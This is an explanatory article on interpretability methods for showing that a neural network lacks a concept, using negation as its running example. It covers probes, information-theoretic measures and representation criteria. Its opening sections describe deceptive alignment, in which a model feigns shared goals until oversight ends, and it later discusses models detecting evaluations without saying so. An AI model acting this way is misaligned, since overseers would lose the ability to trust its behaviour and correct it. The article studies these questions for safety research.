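# Establishing that a neural network does not represent a given concept

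## Why anyone needs to show that a network lacks a concept

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes concepts into it. If a trained network treats negated sentences differently from affirmative ones, it does so because the difference helped during training. Interpretability researchers therefore have to examine the trained network to find out which distinctions it makes and where. They typically show that a network represents a particular concept. It is harder to show that a network does not represent a given concept at a given point in its training.

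A concept here is a property of inputs or situations, defined precisely enough that people can label which cases have it. The example here is negation, which is present in "She did not leave" and absent from "She did leave."

### Goals made out of concepts

The demand for such negative findings comes from arguments about AI risk. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about hypothetical systems that learn the way brains do, holds that an agent can like, dislike or pursue something only if it already has a learned concept of it in its world-model, the internal model it uses to predict its surroundings. People who like football, for example, have a concept of football. They might enjoy a pattern they have never noticed once they meet it, but they cannot plan to bring it about before then. A reader objected that a cat lover surely already likes an unfamiliar species of cat. Byrnes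 answered that the cat lover neither likes nor dislikes the species before first encountering it, and would like it only if the thought of it came up.

Byrnes also proposes a mechanism that explains why the concept has to come first. When something good or bad happens, the learning process attaches value to whatever thought is active at that moment, so a thought the system cannot form cannot acquire value. People have long worried that an AI trained by reward would try to seize control of its reward signal. To set out to do that, it would first need a concept of reward, and then an episode in which that concept acquires value. This idea is reassuring about weak models, because it implies that a model with no concept of its own training, for example, has no goals about its training. Whether a missing concept really rules out a goal is a further question, which arises only once somebody has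 shown that the concept is missing.

In deceptive alignment, a model picks up the wrong goal, comes to understand that it is in training, and behaves well until oversight ends so that it can pursue that goal later. David Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, says the danger depends on the order in which four ingredients appear: goals about the outside world, goals that reach beyond the current training episode, a concept of the base goal (what the trainers are trying to instil), and situational awareness, meaning the model's understanding that it is in training and that its actions affect how training changes it. If the model has a concept of the base goal before it becomes strongly goal-directed, training can direct its emerging goal at that existing concept. But if a different goal forms first, the model can later learn what the trainers want and use that knowledge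 to appear to share their goal.

In one of Wheaton's examples, trainers want a model to follow instructions within ethical limits, but the model misunderstands those limits. If its goal is to follow instructions within the limits as it understands them, it can't pretend to share the trainers' aim, because it has no concept of that aim separate from its own goal. Its mistakes lower its reward, and training corrects them. But a model with the same misunderstanding can start deceiving the trainers at once if its own goal, represented by a separate concept, is to make paperclips.

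Both arguments depend on what the network represents at a given moment in training. Wheaton relies on one claim of presence and one of absence. The first is that a model fresh from pre-training (the long first stage, in which it learns to predict text) already represents the key parts of the base goal, such as following directions. The second is that pre-training is unlikely to produce situational awareness, since very little internet text would help a model work out that it is a model. Wheaton supports both claims by reasoning about what training rewards, without measuring any network, but someone could test them by measurement.

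### Activations, layers and probes

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often a thousand or more. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer makes two additions to a token's list. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network, the MLP, reworks each token's list on its own:

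*h*(new) = *h*(old) + attention output + MLP output

The numbers at any stage of this process are the network's activations. They change with each input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. At the start, the list of numbers for "leave" is the same in "She did not leave" as in "She did leave", except for the effect of the word's position. A few layers later the two lists differ because attention has added information about "not" to the list for "leave". A researcher looking for negation looks for differences like this that hold across thousands of sentences.

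A probe is a second, much smaller model that predicts the concept from the activations. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the probe's weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A nonlinear probe adds one or more layers between the activations and the output. The researcher leaves the original network unchanged and trains only the probe, adjusting *w* and *b* so that its predictions match the labels on the training examples as closely as possible.

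The score that counts is the probe's score on held-out examples, which were not used to fit it. A high score on the examples used for fitting means very little, because a linear probe that reads 1,000 activations can sort practically any 1,000 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, applied this procedure to negation. They took 40,000 English sentences containing exactly one "not" and 40,000 containing none, ran them through four older language models of the BERT and RoBERTa families, and kept the activations of one randomly chosen token per sentence. They excluded "not" itself, the fragments of contractions like "don't", and any auxiliary verb that could form such a contraction, because these would reveal the answer. In "She did not leave", only "She" and "leave" were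 eligible. They trained nonlinear probes on 64,000 examples and tested them on the other 16,000. The probes were right on between 72.1 and 76.6 per cent of these, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so the activations of the other words carry some information about whether a sentence contains "not".

To argue that a network learns one concept before another, researchers can repeat such a measurement on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed twelve linguistic concepts through 19 checkpoints of two small models and found that probe performance usually climbed throughout training. When a score keeps climbing, researchers have to choose a threshold before they can say which concept the network learned first.

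### Watching the model, or asking it

Research on negation shows the risk of judging a network only by its outputs, even though that would be easier than examining its internals. Kletz and colleagues recount that earlier researchers gave models pairs such as "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...", saw much the same predictions for both, and concluded that the models largely ignore negation. Others then used short passages in which the context determined the right answer, and drew the opposite conclusion.

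Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, show how such a conflict can come about. They gave six openly available models prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ...", each paired with the same prompt without the negation, and checked which of two candidate answers the model preferred. The models were right 92 to 97 per cent of the time on the plain prompts, but only 45 to 58 per cent on the negated ones, which is about chance. Yet in 95 to 98 per cent of pairs, adding the negation shifted the model's preference towards the correct answer, though often not far enough. By the fourth layer, a linear classifier could detect "not" almost perfectly from the activations at the negated phrase. The errors came from later attention layers, which promoted whatever word usually goes with the topic. Blocking those layers from drawing on earlier words raised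 accuracy on negated prompts to between 64 and 69 per cent at the best setting for each model.

Some of this evidence comes from outputs, since the shift in preference shows up in the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, so finer behavioural tests do help. But accuracy alone would have misled anyone trying to work out when the model learned the concept. Across saved checkpoints of OLMo2, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training and recovered later, while the shift in the right direction was present from an early stage.

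Relying on what a model says about itself has its own problems. A network partway through training may not answer questions at all, and a finished one writes what its training has shaped it to write. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studies whether models detect that they are being tested, which is a small part of what Wheaton means by situational awareness. In all six models, the probe for the best layer separated test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. The same models almost never mentioned being tested, and a judge model found no sign of it in at least 93.9 per cent of their responses. For two of the models, the study also covered the checkpoint from the end of pre-training. At that stage,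 more than 99 per cent of responses showed no sign of it, but the probes already separated the two kinds of prompt.

This is only slightly relevant to Wheaton's claim that pre-training leaves situational awareness undeveloped, because telling exam questions from chat falls far short of understanding that one is in training.

### One success, many failures

A researcher who probes a network for negation and gets a score of 50 per cent has not shown that the network lacks the concept. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, that a probe's score depends on the network, the data that trained it, the probe, and the data used to fit and score the probe. It also depends on the layer and token at which the researcher read the activations. One combination of probe, layer and token with a good held-out score is enough to show that a concept is present,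 provided that proper controls rule out other explanations. Absence is a claim about every combination, and a network with 32 layers reading a ten-token sentence has 320 places to look, even before anyone varies the type of probe or the amount of data.

Heidari and colleagues used a probe to separate tests from conversations in Nemotron3-49B, one of the models they studied. When they applied it to activations at the last token of the prompt, it did well in the earliest layers but dropped to around chance in the rest of the network. It could separate the two in the middle layers, however, when they averaged the activations over all the tokens. Someone who had looked only at the last token, a common choice, could have wrongly reported that the middle layers do not carry the distinction.

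This kind of work can go wrong in two opposite ways, and the first is to declare a concept absent when it is only hidden. Belinkov quotes one influential study as holding that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a more recent survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), lists inferring a property's absence from a low probe score among the inappropriate uses of probing. It also says that verifying a capability's absence requires looking inside the network, because behavioural tests can only confirm presence. Neither behavioural tests nor a low probe score, then, can establish that a concept is absent.

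The opposite error is to mistake an unused trace for a concept. Activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads, and a probe will still find them. A trace can also be much less specific than its label. Kletz and colleagues repeated their experiment on one of the four models, RoBERTa-large, with ordinary words in place of "not". The probes detected "house", "often", "big" and "wrote" elsewhere in the sentence with 75 to 81 per cent accuracy, against 76.6 for "not". The probes for "not" did about three points better on tokens inside its scope, the part of the sentence it reverses, but three of the four ordinary words showed a larger advantage for tokens in their own clause. The apparent grasp of negation may be only a general tendency of words to carry traces of other words in the same clause.

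Probes for whether a model is being tested have a similar weakness. According to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), standard probes labelled more than 94 per cent of one set of deployment prompts as tests, apparently because they responded to the prompts' format. Probes fitted on pairs that separated format from context did learn the intended distinction. The same doubt applies to part of the result from Heidari and colleagues. They built their probe from sixteen pairs of short prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, which should keep format largely out of the probe. But they scored it on how well it separated everyday chats from benchmark items, which differ in many ways besides whether the model is being tested.

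Whether the danger lies in missing a concept that is present or detecting one that is absent depends on the argument. Byrnes reasons that a weak model cannot want what it has no concept of, so overlooking a hidden concept would make the model look safer than it is. The central step in Wheaton's case for expecting aligned models requires the concept of the base goal to be present early, so the false reassurance would come from mistaking a stray trace for that concept.

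## Deciding what "does not represent" is to mean

Someone who claims that a network does not represent negation could mean any of four things:

- The activations carry no information about whether a sentence is negated.
- No probe of a stated class, such as the linear probes, can read it from the activations.
- The network's behaviour does not depend on it.
- The network does not readily learn to tell negated sentences from others when someone shows it a few labelled examples.

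These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a network while another is false. The claim about information is the strongest, and it is false for most concepts. The claim about probes is weaker, and researchers can test it by measurement. The claims about behaviour and learning differ in kind because they concern how the network uses its activations and how a little more training would change it.

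### No information at all

Information theory treats information as a reduction in uncertainty. Write C for the label (negated or not), X for the input sentence and A for the activations at some layer. The uncertainty about the label, H(C), is the average of −log₂ *p*(C), which comes to 1 bit when half the sentences are negated. The mutual information between the label and the activations is the amount by which knowing the activations lowers that uncertainty:

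*I*(C; A) = H(C) − H(C | A)

The activations carry no information about negation if negated and affirmative sentences produce exactly the same distribution of activations.

The data-processing inequality limits what a layer can do to this quantity. The network computes A from X, so anyone who has the sentence could work out the activations, and learning them would add nothing: H(C | X, A) = H(C | X). Extra knowledge never raises uncertainty on average, so H(C | X, A) is at most H(C | A). Putting the two together gives

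H(C | X) ≤ H(C | A), and therefore *I*(C; A) ≤ *I*(C; X)

A layer can therefore lose information about the label but cannot add any. If it gives every sentence different activations, it loses none, because the activations are in principle enough to identify the sentence that produced them. The activations then contain as much information about the label as the sentence does.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues applied this argument to BERT in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They assumed that no two words in context ever get identical activations. They considered this mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many lists of real numbers, so an exact coincidence is extremely unlikely. Under this assumption, BERT's activations for a sentence hold exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. They concluded that probing,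 understood as a search for information, "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all".

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved a version of the assumption for decoder-only transformers, the usual design for text-generating models, in which a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. They showed that two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same activations at the last token, both with random starting weights and after any finite number of ordinary training steps. The proof requires smooth components, and the result can fail under quantization (storing numbers with fewer digits). But in billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two different prompts with the same activations, and their algorithm recovered the exact text of prompts from one layer's activations.

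Whether a sentence contains "not" depends only on the sentence itself, so in a sample where half the sentences contain it, the activations for the whole sentence carry the full 1 bit of information about this at every layer. This is also true of an untrained network, because the proof covers random weights. The probes of Kletz and colleagues, which used the activations of one word at a time, recovered well under 1 bit. Pimentel and colleagues assume that the activations of a single word in BERT already identify the sentence. On that assumption, the shortfall comes entirely from the probes and the data used to fit them.

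Strict absence does hold in some cases. When a decoder-only model reads "She did not leave", the activations at "She" cannot carry information about the "not" two words later, beyond how likely "She" makes it. Activations also cannot determine a property that the input leaves open. If a network receives exactly the same prompts in tests and in real use, no layer can carry information about which is which. This is about as firm as a negative finding gets, but it shows only that the network lacks information about its situation. The network could still have the concept of a test and be unable to tell whether it is in one.

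Outside such cases, researchers can only look for information with the most powerful probes they have. The usual score for this is log loss, which penalises a probe by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. A probe that always answers "50 per cent" loses 1 bit per sentence, and one that gives the correct label 90 per cent loses about 0.15 bits. A probe's average log loss is never lower than H(C | A), so

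*I*(C; A) ≥ H(C) − (the probe's average log loss)

A probe that performs well therefore proves that information is present, but poor performance does not prove that it is absent, because the inequality still holds when the right-hand side is zero.

Pimentel and colleagues ran into this problem in their own experiments. They predicted parts of speech in eleven languages from the activations of a multilingual BERT or from fastText vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence. BERT's activations must hold at least as much information, because they identify the word as well as its context. The team trained 50 nonlinear probes for each estimate and kept the best. In six of the eleven languages, the probes still got no more information out of BERT than out of fastText, and usually less. In Turkish, for example, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText,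 so the probes had missed information that BERT's activations must contain.

### Nothing a stated class of probes can read

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used the same mathematics to argue instead that probing should not try to estimate mutual information. Mutual information ignores how hard it is to extract an answer. If a function gave every sentence its own serial number, the numbers would carry as much mutual information about negation as BERT's activations do, but nobody could tell from a number whether its sentence was negated without a list matching numbers to sentences.

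Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a measure that counts this work. First choose a class V of predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains after reading the activations is the lowest average log loss that any member of the class can reach:

Hᵥ(C | A) = the minimum, over all *f* in V, of the average of −log₂ *f*[A](C)

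Here *f*[A](C) is the probability that the predictor *f* gives to the correct label after reading A. Hᵥ(C) is the same quantity for predictors that read nothing and can only make a constant guess. Usable information is the difference:

*I*ᵥ(A → C) = Hᵥ(C) − Hᵥ(C | A)

If half the sentences are negated, Hᵥ(C) is 1 bit. If the best linear probe has an average log loss of 0.4 bits, the activations hold 0.6 bits of linearly usable information about negation. Claiming absence in this sense means claiming that the information usable by a named class of probes is zero or, in practice, below a stated amount. Researchers test the claim by fitting the best probe they can find in the class and comparing its log loss on held-out examples with that of a constant guess.

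If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With any narrower class, the two can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which carries all the information in the original text. A program that analyses ordinary language can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message. Decryption therefore creates usable information, although by the data-processing inequality it cannot increase mutual information. A network's layers can also create usable information, so a concept that no linear probe can read at layer 3 may be easy to read at layer 4.

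Unlike mutual information, usable information can support a negative finding. Xu and colleagues proved a limit on how far an estimate from a finite sample can stray from the true value. The limit depends on how flexible the class is. For linear predictors with bounded weights, it halves each time the sample size quadruples. If the class is simple enough and the sample large enough, an estimate near zero means that no member of the class could do much better.

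A probing result that a network does not represent a concept covers only the class of probes tested. Hewitt and colleagues describe the choice of class as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the concept. Some researchers prefer simple probes, which can compute little themselves, while Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex. A claim of absence based on simple probes may be wrong because the network could encode the concept in a form those probes cannot decode.

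### Two bits and their exclusive-or

For example, "It is (not) true that she did (not) leave" has four versions. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the first "not" is present and 0 otherwise, and define *x*₂ the same way for the second. Suppose all four versions are equally common. Two "not"s cancel out, so the sentence means that she stayed only when it contains exactly one, which is the exclusive-or of *x*₁ and *x*₂. Suppose a layer stores *x*₁ on one axis and *x*₂ on another.

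| Sentence | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | She stayed (exclusive-or) | Answer of the rule "*x*₁ + *x*₂ > ½" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is true that she left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It is true that she did not leave | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It is not true that she left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It is not true that she did not leave | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Together the two numbers determine whether she stayed, so the activations carry 1 full bit of mutual information about it. A linear probe gives each sentence the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* and converts the score into a probability. The score averages (*w*₁ + *w*₂)/2 + *b* over the two sentences in which she stayed, and also over the two in which she left. Log loss is a convex function of the score, so replacing both scores in each pair with their average never increases the mean loss. The probe therefore does no better than a constant guess, which has a loss of at least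 1 bit when both answers are equally common. Since this holds for any weights, the linearly usable information is zero.

*LEACE* (2023), a paper about removing concepts from a network's activations, proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, on any convex loss, if and only if the activations have the same average for every label. Researchers call such activations linearly guarded, a term that *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) bases on usable information.

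Judged by accuracy, though, the linear rule in the table's last column does rather well, classifying three of the four sentences correctly. Its one mistake is on the sentence with the highest score, where a probe built on the rule is most confident, and log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A probe with the score 2(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − 1 has a loss of about 0.45 bits on each of the three sentences it gets right and 4.4 bits on the fourth. The average is 1.44 bits, which is worse than guessing.

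AUROC agrees with log loss in this example because every linear score gets 0.5, but the two measures can disagree in others. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even when the averages are equal, some linear scores can still be informative as measured by AUROC. A linear probe fitted to the optimum with ordinary log loss would still give a constant score, and so an AUROC of exactly 0.5, on the data used to fit it. A claim that linear probes cannot read a concept therefore needs to specify the measure as well as the class of probe.

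Adding a single product, *x*₁*x*₂, solves the problem, because *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ equals the exclusive-or in all four cases. A small nonlinear probe would learn something equivalent and score perfectly. But its success would not show that the network had combined the two negations, since the probe could have done that itself. The linear probe's failure is just as inconclusive, because the network's next MLP is also nonlinear and could combine them. *LEACE* states that if no predictor in a class can beat a constant guess, the network cannot use the concept either, provided that the class is expressive enough relative to the network. Linear probes are often not expressive enough when several nonlinear layers are still to come.

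### When a failed probe certifies absence

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states the same limit precisely for a single pair of inputs. If a probe gives two inputs different outputs, the network's activations for them must differ, because the probe's output depends only on those activations. The activations may also differ when the outputs are the same. In the exclusive-or example, a linear probe that weights both axes equally gives the same score to "It is true that she did not leave" and "It is not true that she left", although the layer stores them at different points.

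Mahran concludes that a probe can establish that a distinction is present, but can establish that it is absent only if the probe preserves all the information in the activations. Almost no probe in use does this. A linear probe, for example, reduces a thousand numbers to one score, so many different activations produce the same output.

Mahran's result is a matter of logic, so more data or better fitting cannot change it. Only a probe that loses no information could certify that a distinction is absent. But given the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, such a probe would find different activations for practically any two different prompts, so it could almost never certify absence in the strict sense. Mahran's result does not undermine claims about usable information, because someone who reports that no linear probe can read a concept has already limited the claim to what linear probes preserve.

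### No effect on behaviour

A probe may read information from a network's activations that the network does not use. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Similarly, a probe may decode a concept from a network's activations even though the network does not represent it.

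If a network's behaviour does not depend on a concept, its outputs would stay the same if someone changed only the information about that concept in its activations. Researchers test this by making such changes, for instance removing the information or replacing it with its value on another input, and seeing whether the outputs change.

The claim that a network does not use a concept is partly independent of the claims about information and probes. *LEACE* points out that a network can use a concept only if its activations carry information about it, so proving that they carry none would prove the claim. A failed linear probe would not prove it, as the exclusive-or example shows, and a successful probe would not disprove it, because the network may not use what the probe found.

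### What philosophers ask of a representation

According to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, many explanations in cognitive science rely on internal states that have exploitable relations to the world, such as correlations, and that interact to perform some task. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), turned ideas of this kind into three criteria for language models. Under these criteria, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

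Harding attaches a test to each criterion. The activations carry information if researchers can find a successful probe. The system uses that information if removing it, while preserving information about other properties, makes the output worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and researchers remove the information about whether the subject is singular. A model that had used this information should go from giving "is" a much higher probability than "are" to giving them similar probabilities. If it switched to "was" instead, the removal would have damaged something else.

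The test for error corrects the activations instead. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

A network can have a concept and misapply it, as the models that Zhou and colleagues studied seem to do with negation, so errors alone do not show that the concept is absent. Harding distinguishes a network that misrepresents a property from one that does not represent it at all because its activations carry no information about it. Researchers test for that information by looking for a successful probe, so a finding of absence by this criterion depends on how well they searched.

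Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the criterion about error. Harding wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but Yetman argues that neither does so by itself. A driver who always holds a good map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably fail, and one who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that gets only the highways right. Yetman instead proposes four conditions: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the error criterion redundant for its own purposes.

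Neither account defines absence. Yetman presents the four conditions as jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary, so a network that fails one of them might still represent the feature. Harding calls the three criteria building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient. A researcher who infers absence from an unmet criterion therefore also has to argue that the criterion is necessary for representing the concept.

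The accounts also differ in scope. Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, whereas Yetman requires a representation to help explain behaviour across a range of tasks. A network might not use negation when it classifies reviews as positive or negative, but depend on it heavily when it answers questions. Evidence from one task therefore cannot support the claim that a network lacks a concept altogether, which is the kind of claim Byrnes's argument about goals needs.

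Weaker standards than these are common. In machine learning, people often call any activations a representation, and Yetman objects that this makes the word trivial. A more serious proposal is that representing something means carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that this tradition explains why probes seem relevant to mental representation. However, in the strict sense used by the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, so carrying information cannot by itself account for false representations. The standard is also too broad. Yetman's map carries information about which ink the printer had available, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing the traveller does with the map relates to ink.

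Neuroscience offers a stronger standard. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) and *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) both use four criteria. Sensitivity means that the neural response changes with the feature. Specificity means that it still does so when a related feature stays fixed. For example, low contrast in an image makes an observer less certain about the orientation of its lines. Brain activity that represents this uncertainty should vary with it even when the contrast stays the same, or it may only represent contrast. Invariance means that the response does not change with other features while the feature of interest stays fixed. Functionality means that the response affects behaviour.

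A network can meet these criteria to different degrees. The traces of "not" that Kletz and colleagues found show sensitivity but little specificity, because ordinary words left similar traces. Invariance would be even harder to satisfy, because the activations that represent negation would have to stay the same whatever the topic or length of the sentence.

A stricter standard for representation makes absence easier to show, but showing it rules out less. A network that fails a test of invariance may still have a rough, topic-bound version of negation that affects its answers in thousands of cases. A proof that the activations carry no information about a concept would rule out every kind of use, but such a proof is almost never possible when the input determines the concept. An intermediate standard requires showing that the activations contain no information about the concept that is usable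 by a class of probes at least as powerful as the rest of the network, along with evidence from interventions that behaviour does not depend on the concept.

### Not learned from a few examples

Saying that a network does not represent a concept can also mean that it would be slow to learn the concept. A researcher can make this claim definite by specifying a small number of labelled examples and a level of performance that the network will not reach after training on them. Fine-tuning copies of the network on small datasets tests the claim directly.

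Hewitt and colleagues point out that usable information does not measure how many training examples a probe needs, because it depends only on the best predictor in the class. Two networks could have the same usable information about negation even if a probe needed 50 examples to find it in one and 50,000 in the other.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) includes the amount of data in the definition. It considers a learner that starts with no information about how the activations relate to the labels, gives it N labelled examples, and measures how much reading the activations then lowers its log loss. At N = 0 the reduction is zero. As N grows without limit, the reduction approaches the usable information for the class of predictors the learner can choose from, or the full mutual information if that class contains the true relationship.

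In between, the measure can fall below zero, because a learner with few examples can mistake chance patterns in them for real ones and do worse than if it had ignored the activations. Pimentel and Cotterell applied the measure to parts of speech and sentence structure. With very few examples, large activations like BERT's gave the learner less information than a simple table of probabilities. With plenty of English data, the activations of ALBERT, a related model, gave it the most. A ranking of networks by how well they represent a concept can therefore change with the number of examples.

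A network can also fail a linear probe for a concept and still be quick to learn it. In the exclusive-or example, a linear probe finds nothing, but the network already represents both features and needs only one more step to combine them, which fine-tuning might add quickly. This matters for Byrnes's argument about goals, because if a network could learn a concept from ten examples, the concept's absence today offers protection only until training happens to include them.

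## Designing a test whose failure would mean something

A linear probe for negation that scores 50 per cent on an early checkpoint may have failed because the network lacks the concept, but muddled labels, too few examples, or a method that could not have found negation in any network would produce the same score. A researcher who wants the failure to count as evidence that the concept is absent has to address these other explanations before running the probe.

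### Labels that isolate the concept

"Negation" could mean that a sentence contains the word "not", or that it denies that something happened. The two usually go together, but English can separate them:

| | Meaning: she left | Meaning: she stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "not" | She not only left but slammed the door | She did not leave |
| No "not" | She left | She failed to leave |

If a dataset contains only "She left" and "She did not leave", labeling sentences by whether they contain "not" gives the same labels as labeling them by whether they deny something, so a probe's score can't show which property it detects. To study denial, a researcher also needs sentences that deny something without using "not" and sentences that use "not" without denying anything.

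Overlap of this kind can make an absent concept look present, as it did when the standard probes in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* classified everyday requests in a benchmark's format as tests. It can also make a present concept look absent. The same probes, trained only on benchmark tests and casual chats, detected none of the casually worded test prompts. That result alone would suggest that the network's activations do not distinguish tests from ordinary use without the benchmark format. But a probe trained on all four combinations of source and format detected every casual test prompt. Some doubt remains, because the casual tests and the casual chats came from two different collections of dialogue, which may differ in other ways.

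Sometimes the vocabulary of a prompt is enough to predict its label. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a classifier that only counted words, with no access to any network, separated two classes of prompt in an evaluation-awareness dataset with an AUROC of 0.993. The words "choice" and "would" predicted one class, and "write" and "message" predicted the other. With shuffled labels, its AUROC was about 0.515.

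Other cues are harder to spot. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of an image classifier. They then took images without a horse, for example, that the horse probe had wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to tell these from other images without a horse. The second probe never saw a horse during training, so it could learn only what tends to accompany one. On new images, probes trained this way still detected the intended object with 74 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probes.

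Matched pairs remove such cues by holding everything else constant. *Before the Choice* (2026) uses pairs of small worlds, each with two states on a branch that the model does not take. In one world, the first state leads towards a reward and the second to a dead end. In the other, the states swap roles, while the labels and the chosen action stay the same. A probe that relies on a feature that is the same in both worlds will give the same answer in both and get one of them wrong.

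Researchers can use negation in the same way. "She managed to leave" means that she left, and "She failed to leave" means that she stayed. "She did not manage to leave" means that she stayed, and "She did not fail to leave" means that she left. No single word predicts the answer across the four sentences. But if the members of a pair are matched so closely that they differ in nothing the network could use, even a network that represents the concept perfectly will fail the test.

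### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A probe's score therefore needs to be compared with the score achievable from simple features of the input and the best score achievable from the whole input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls these the floor and the ceiling, and the gap between them the headroom. Garg mostly works with numerical quantities and scores probes by R², the share of a quantity's variation that the predictions account for. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an R² of 0.

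Let T be the quantity the probe has to predict, O the simple features and I the whole input. Then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

share recovered = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Here Var(T) is the variance of T, and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains after predicting T as well as possible from O. The floor is the score a probe must beat to give any evidence that the activations hold more information about T than O does. A bad probe can score below it. For yes-or-no concepts, Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

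A probe's raw score can give a different impression from the share of the headroom it recovers. Garg probed scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on biological variation and partly on how thoroughly the laboratory sequenced each cell. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. But sequencing depth alone gave a floor of 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second, so the probe recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57 and 52 per cent.

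Garg also tested the method where the exact floor and ceiling can be calculated. A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same effect. In Garg's artificial examples, a small transformer received 32 studies, each with an estimated effect *x*ᵢ and a sampling variance σᵢ², which measures the noise in that estimate. The true effect also varied between studies, with a variance τ² that the network never saw. The right weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the network had to infer τ² from the scatter of the estimates. Garg probed for the logarithm of the total weight:

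T = log Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²)

The simple features (O) were the sampling variances, and the whole input (I) consisted of those variances and the estimated effects. Garg then gave the trained network noisier studies, in which sampling error mattered more than the differences between true effects.

| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
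| Share recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The raw score fell by more than a third because noisy estimates reveal less about τ², which lowered the highest achievable score. The network's activations held about as large a share of the available information as before, so the drop is not evidence that the network represented τ² less well. This result applies only to τ², not to the network's overall performance. The error of its final predictions rose twelvefold, and went from 1.03 to about 2.1 times the error of an ideal method that knows τ².

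### When there is no room to fail

A test has no headroom when the floor equals the ceiling. This can happen because simple features are enough to determine the answer. If every negated sentence in a dataset has the form "did not leave" and every affirmative one the form "left", the label can be predicted from the verb alone. It can also happen because the input contains too little information, as when a text-generating model has processed "She" but not yet "did not leave". In either case, a probe that scores no higher than the floor is uninformative about the network.

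Garg found an example in published work on whether chatbots represent their users. Probes of Llama-2-Chat predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. A classifier that used only the wording of the conversations reached 92 to 98 per cent, because language models, including Llama-2-Chat, had written the conversations to reflect those attributes. For education, the probe was right 96 per cent of the time and the wording classifier 97 per cent, which gives a recovered share of −0.24. Despite its size, that figure is not strong evidence of absence, because it is a one-point difference divided by the three points between the wording classifier and perfect accuracy. Garg concludes that these scores can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users.

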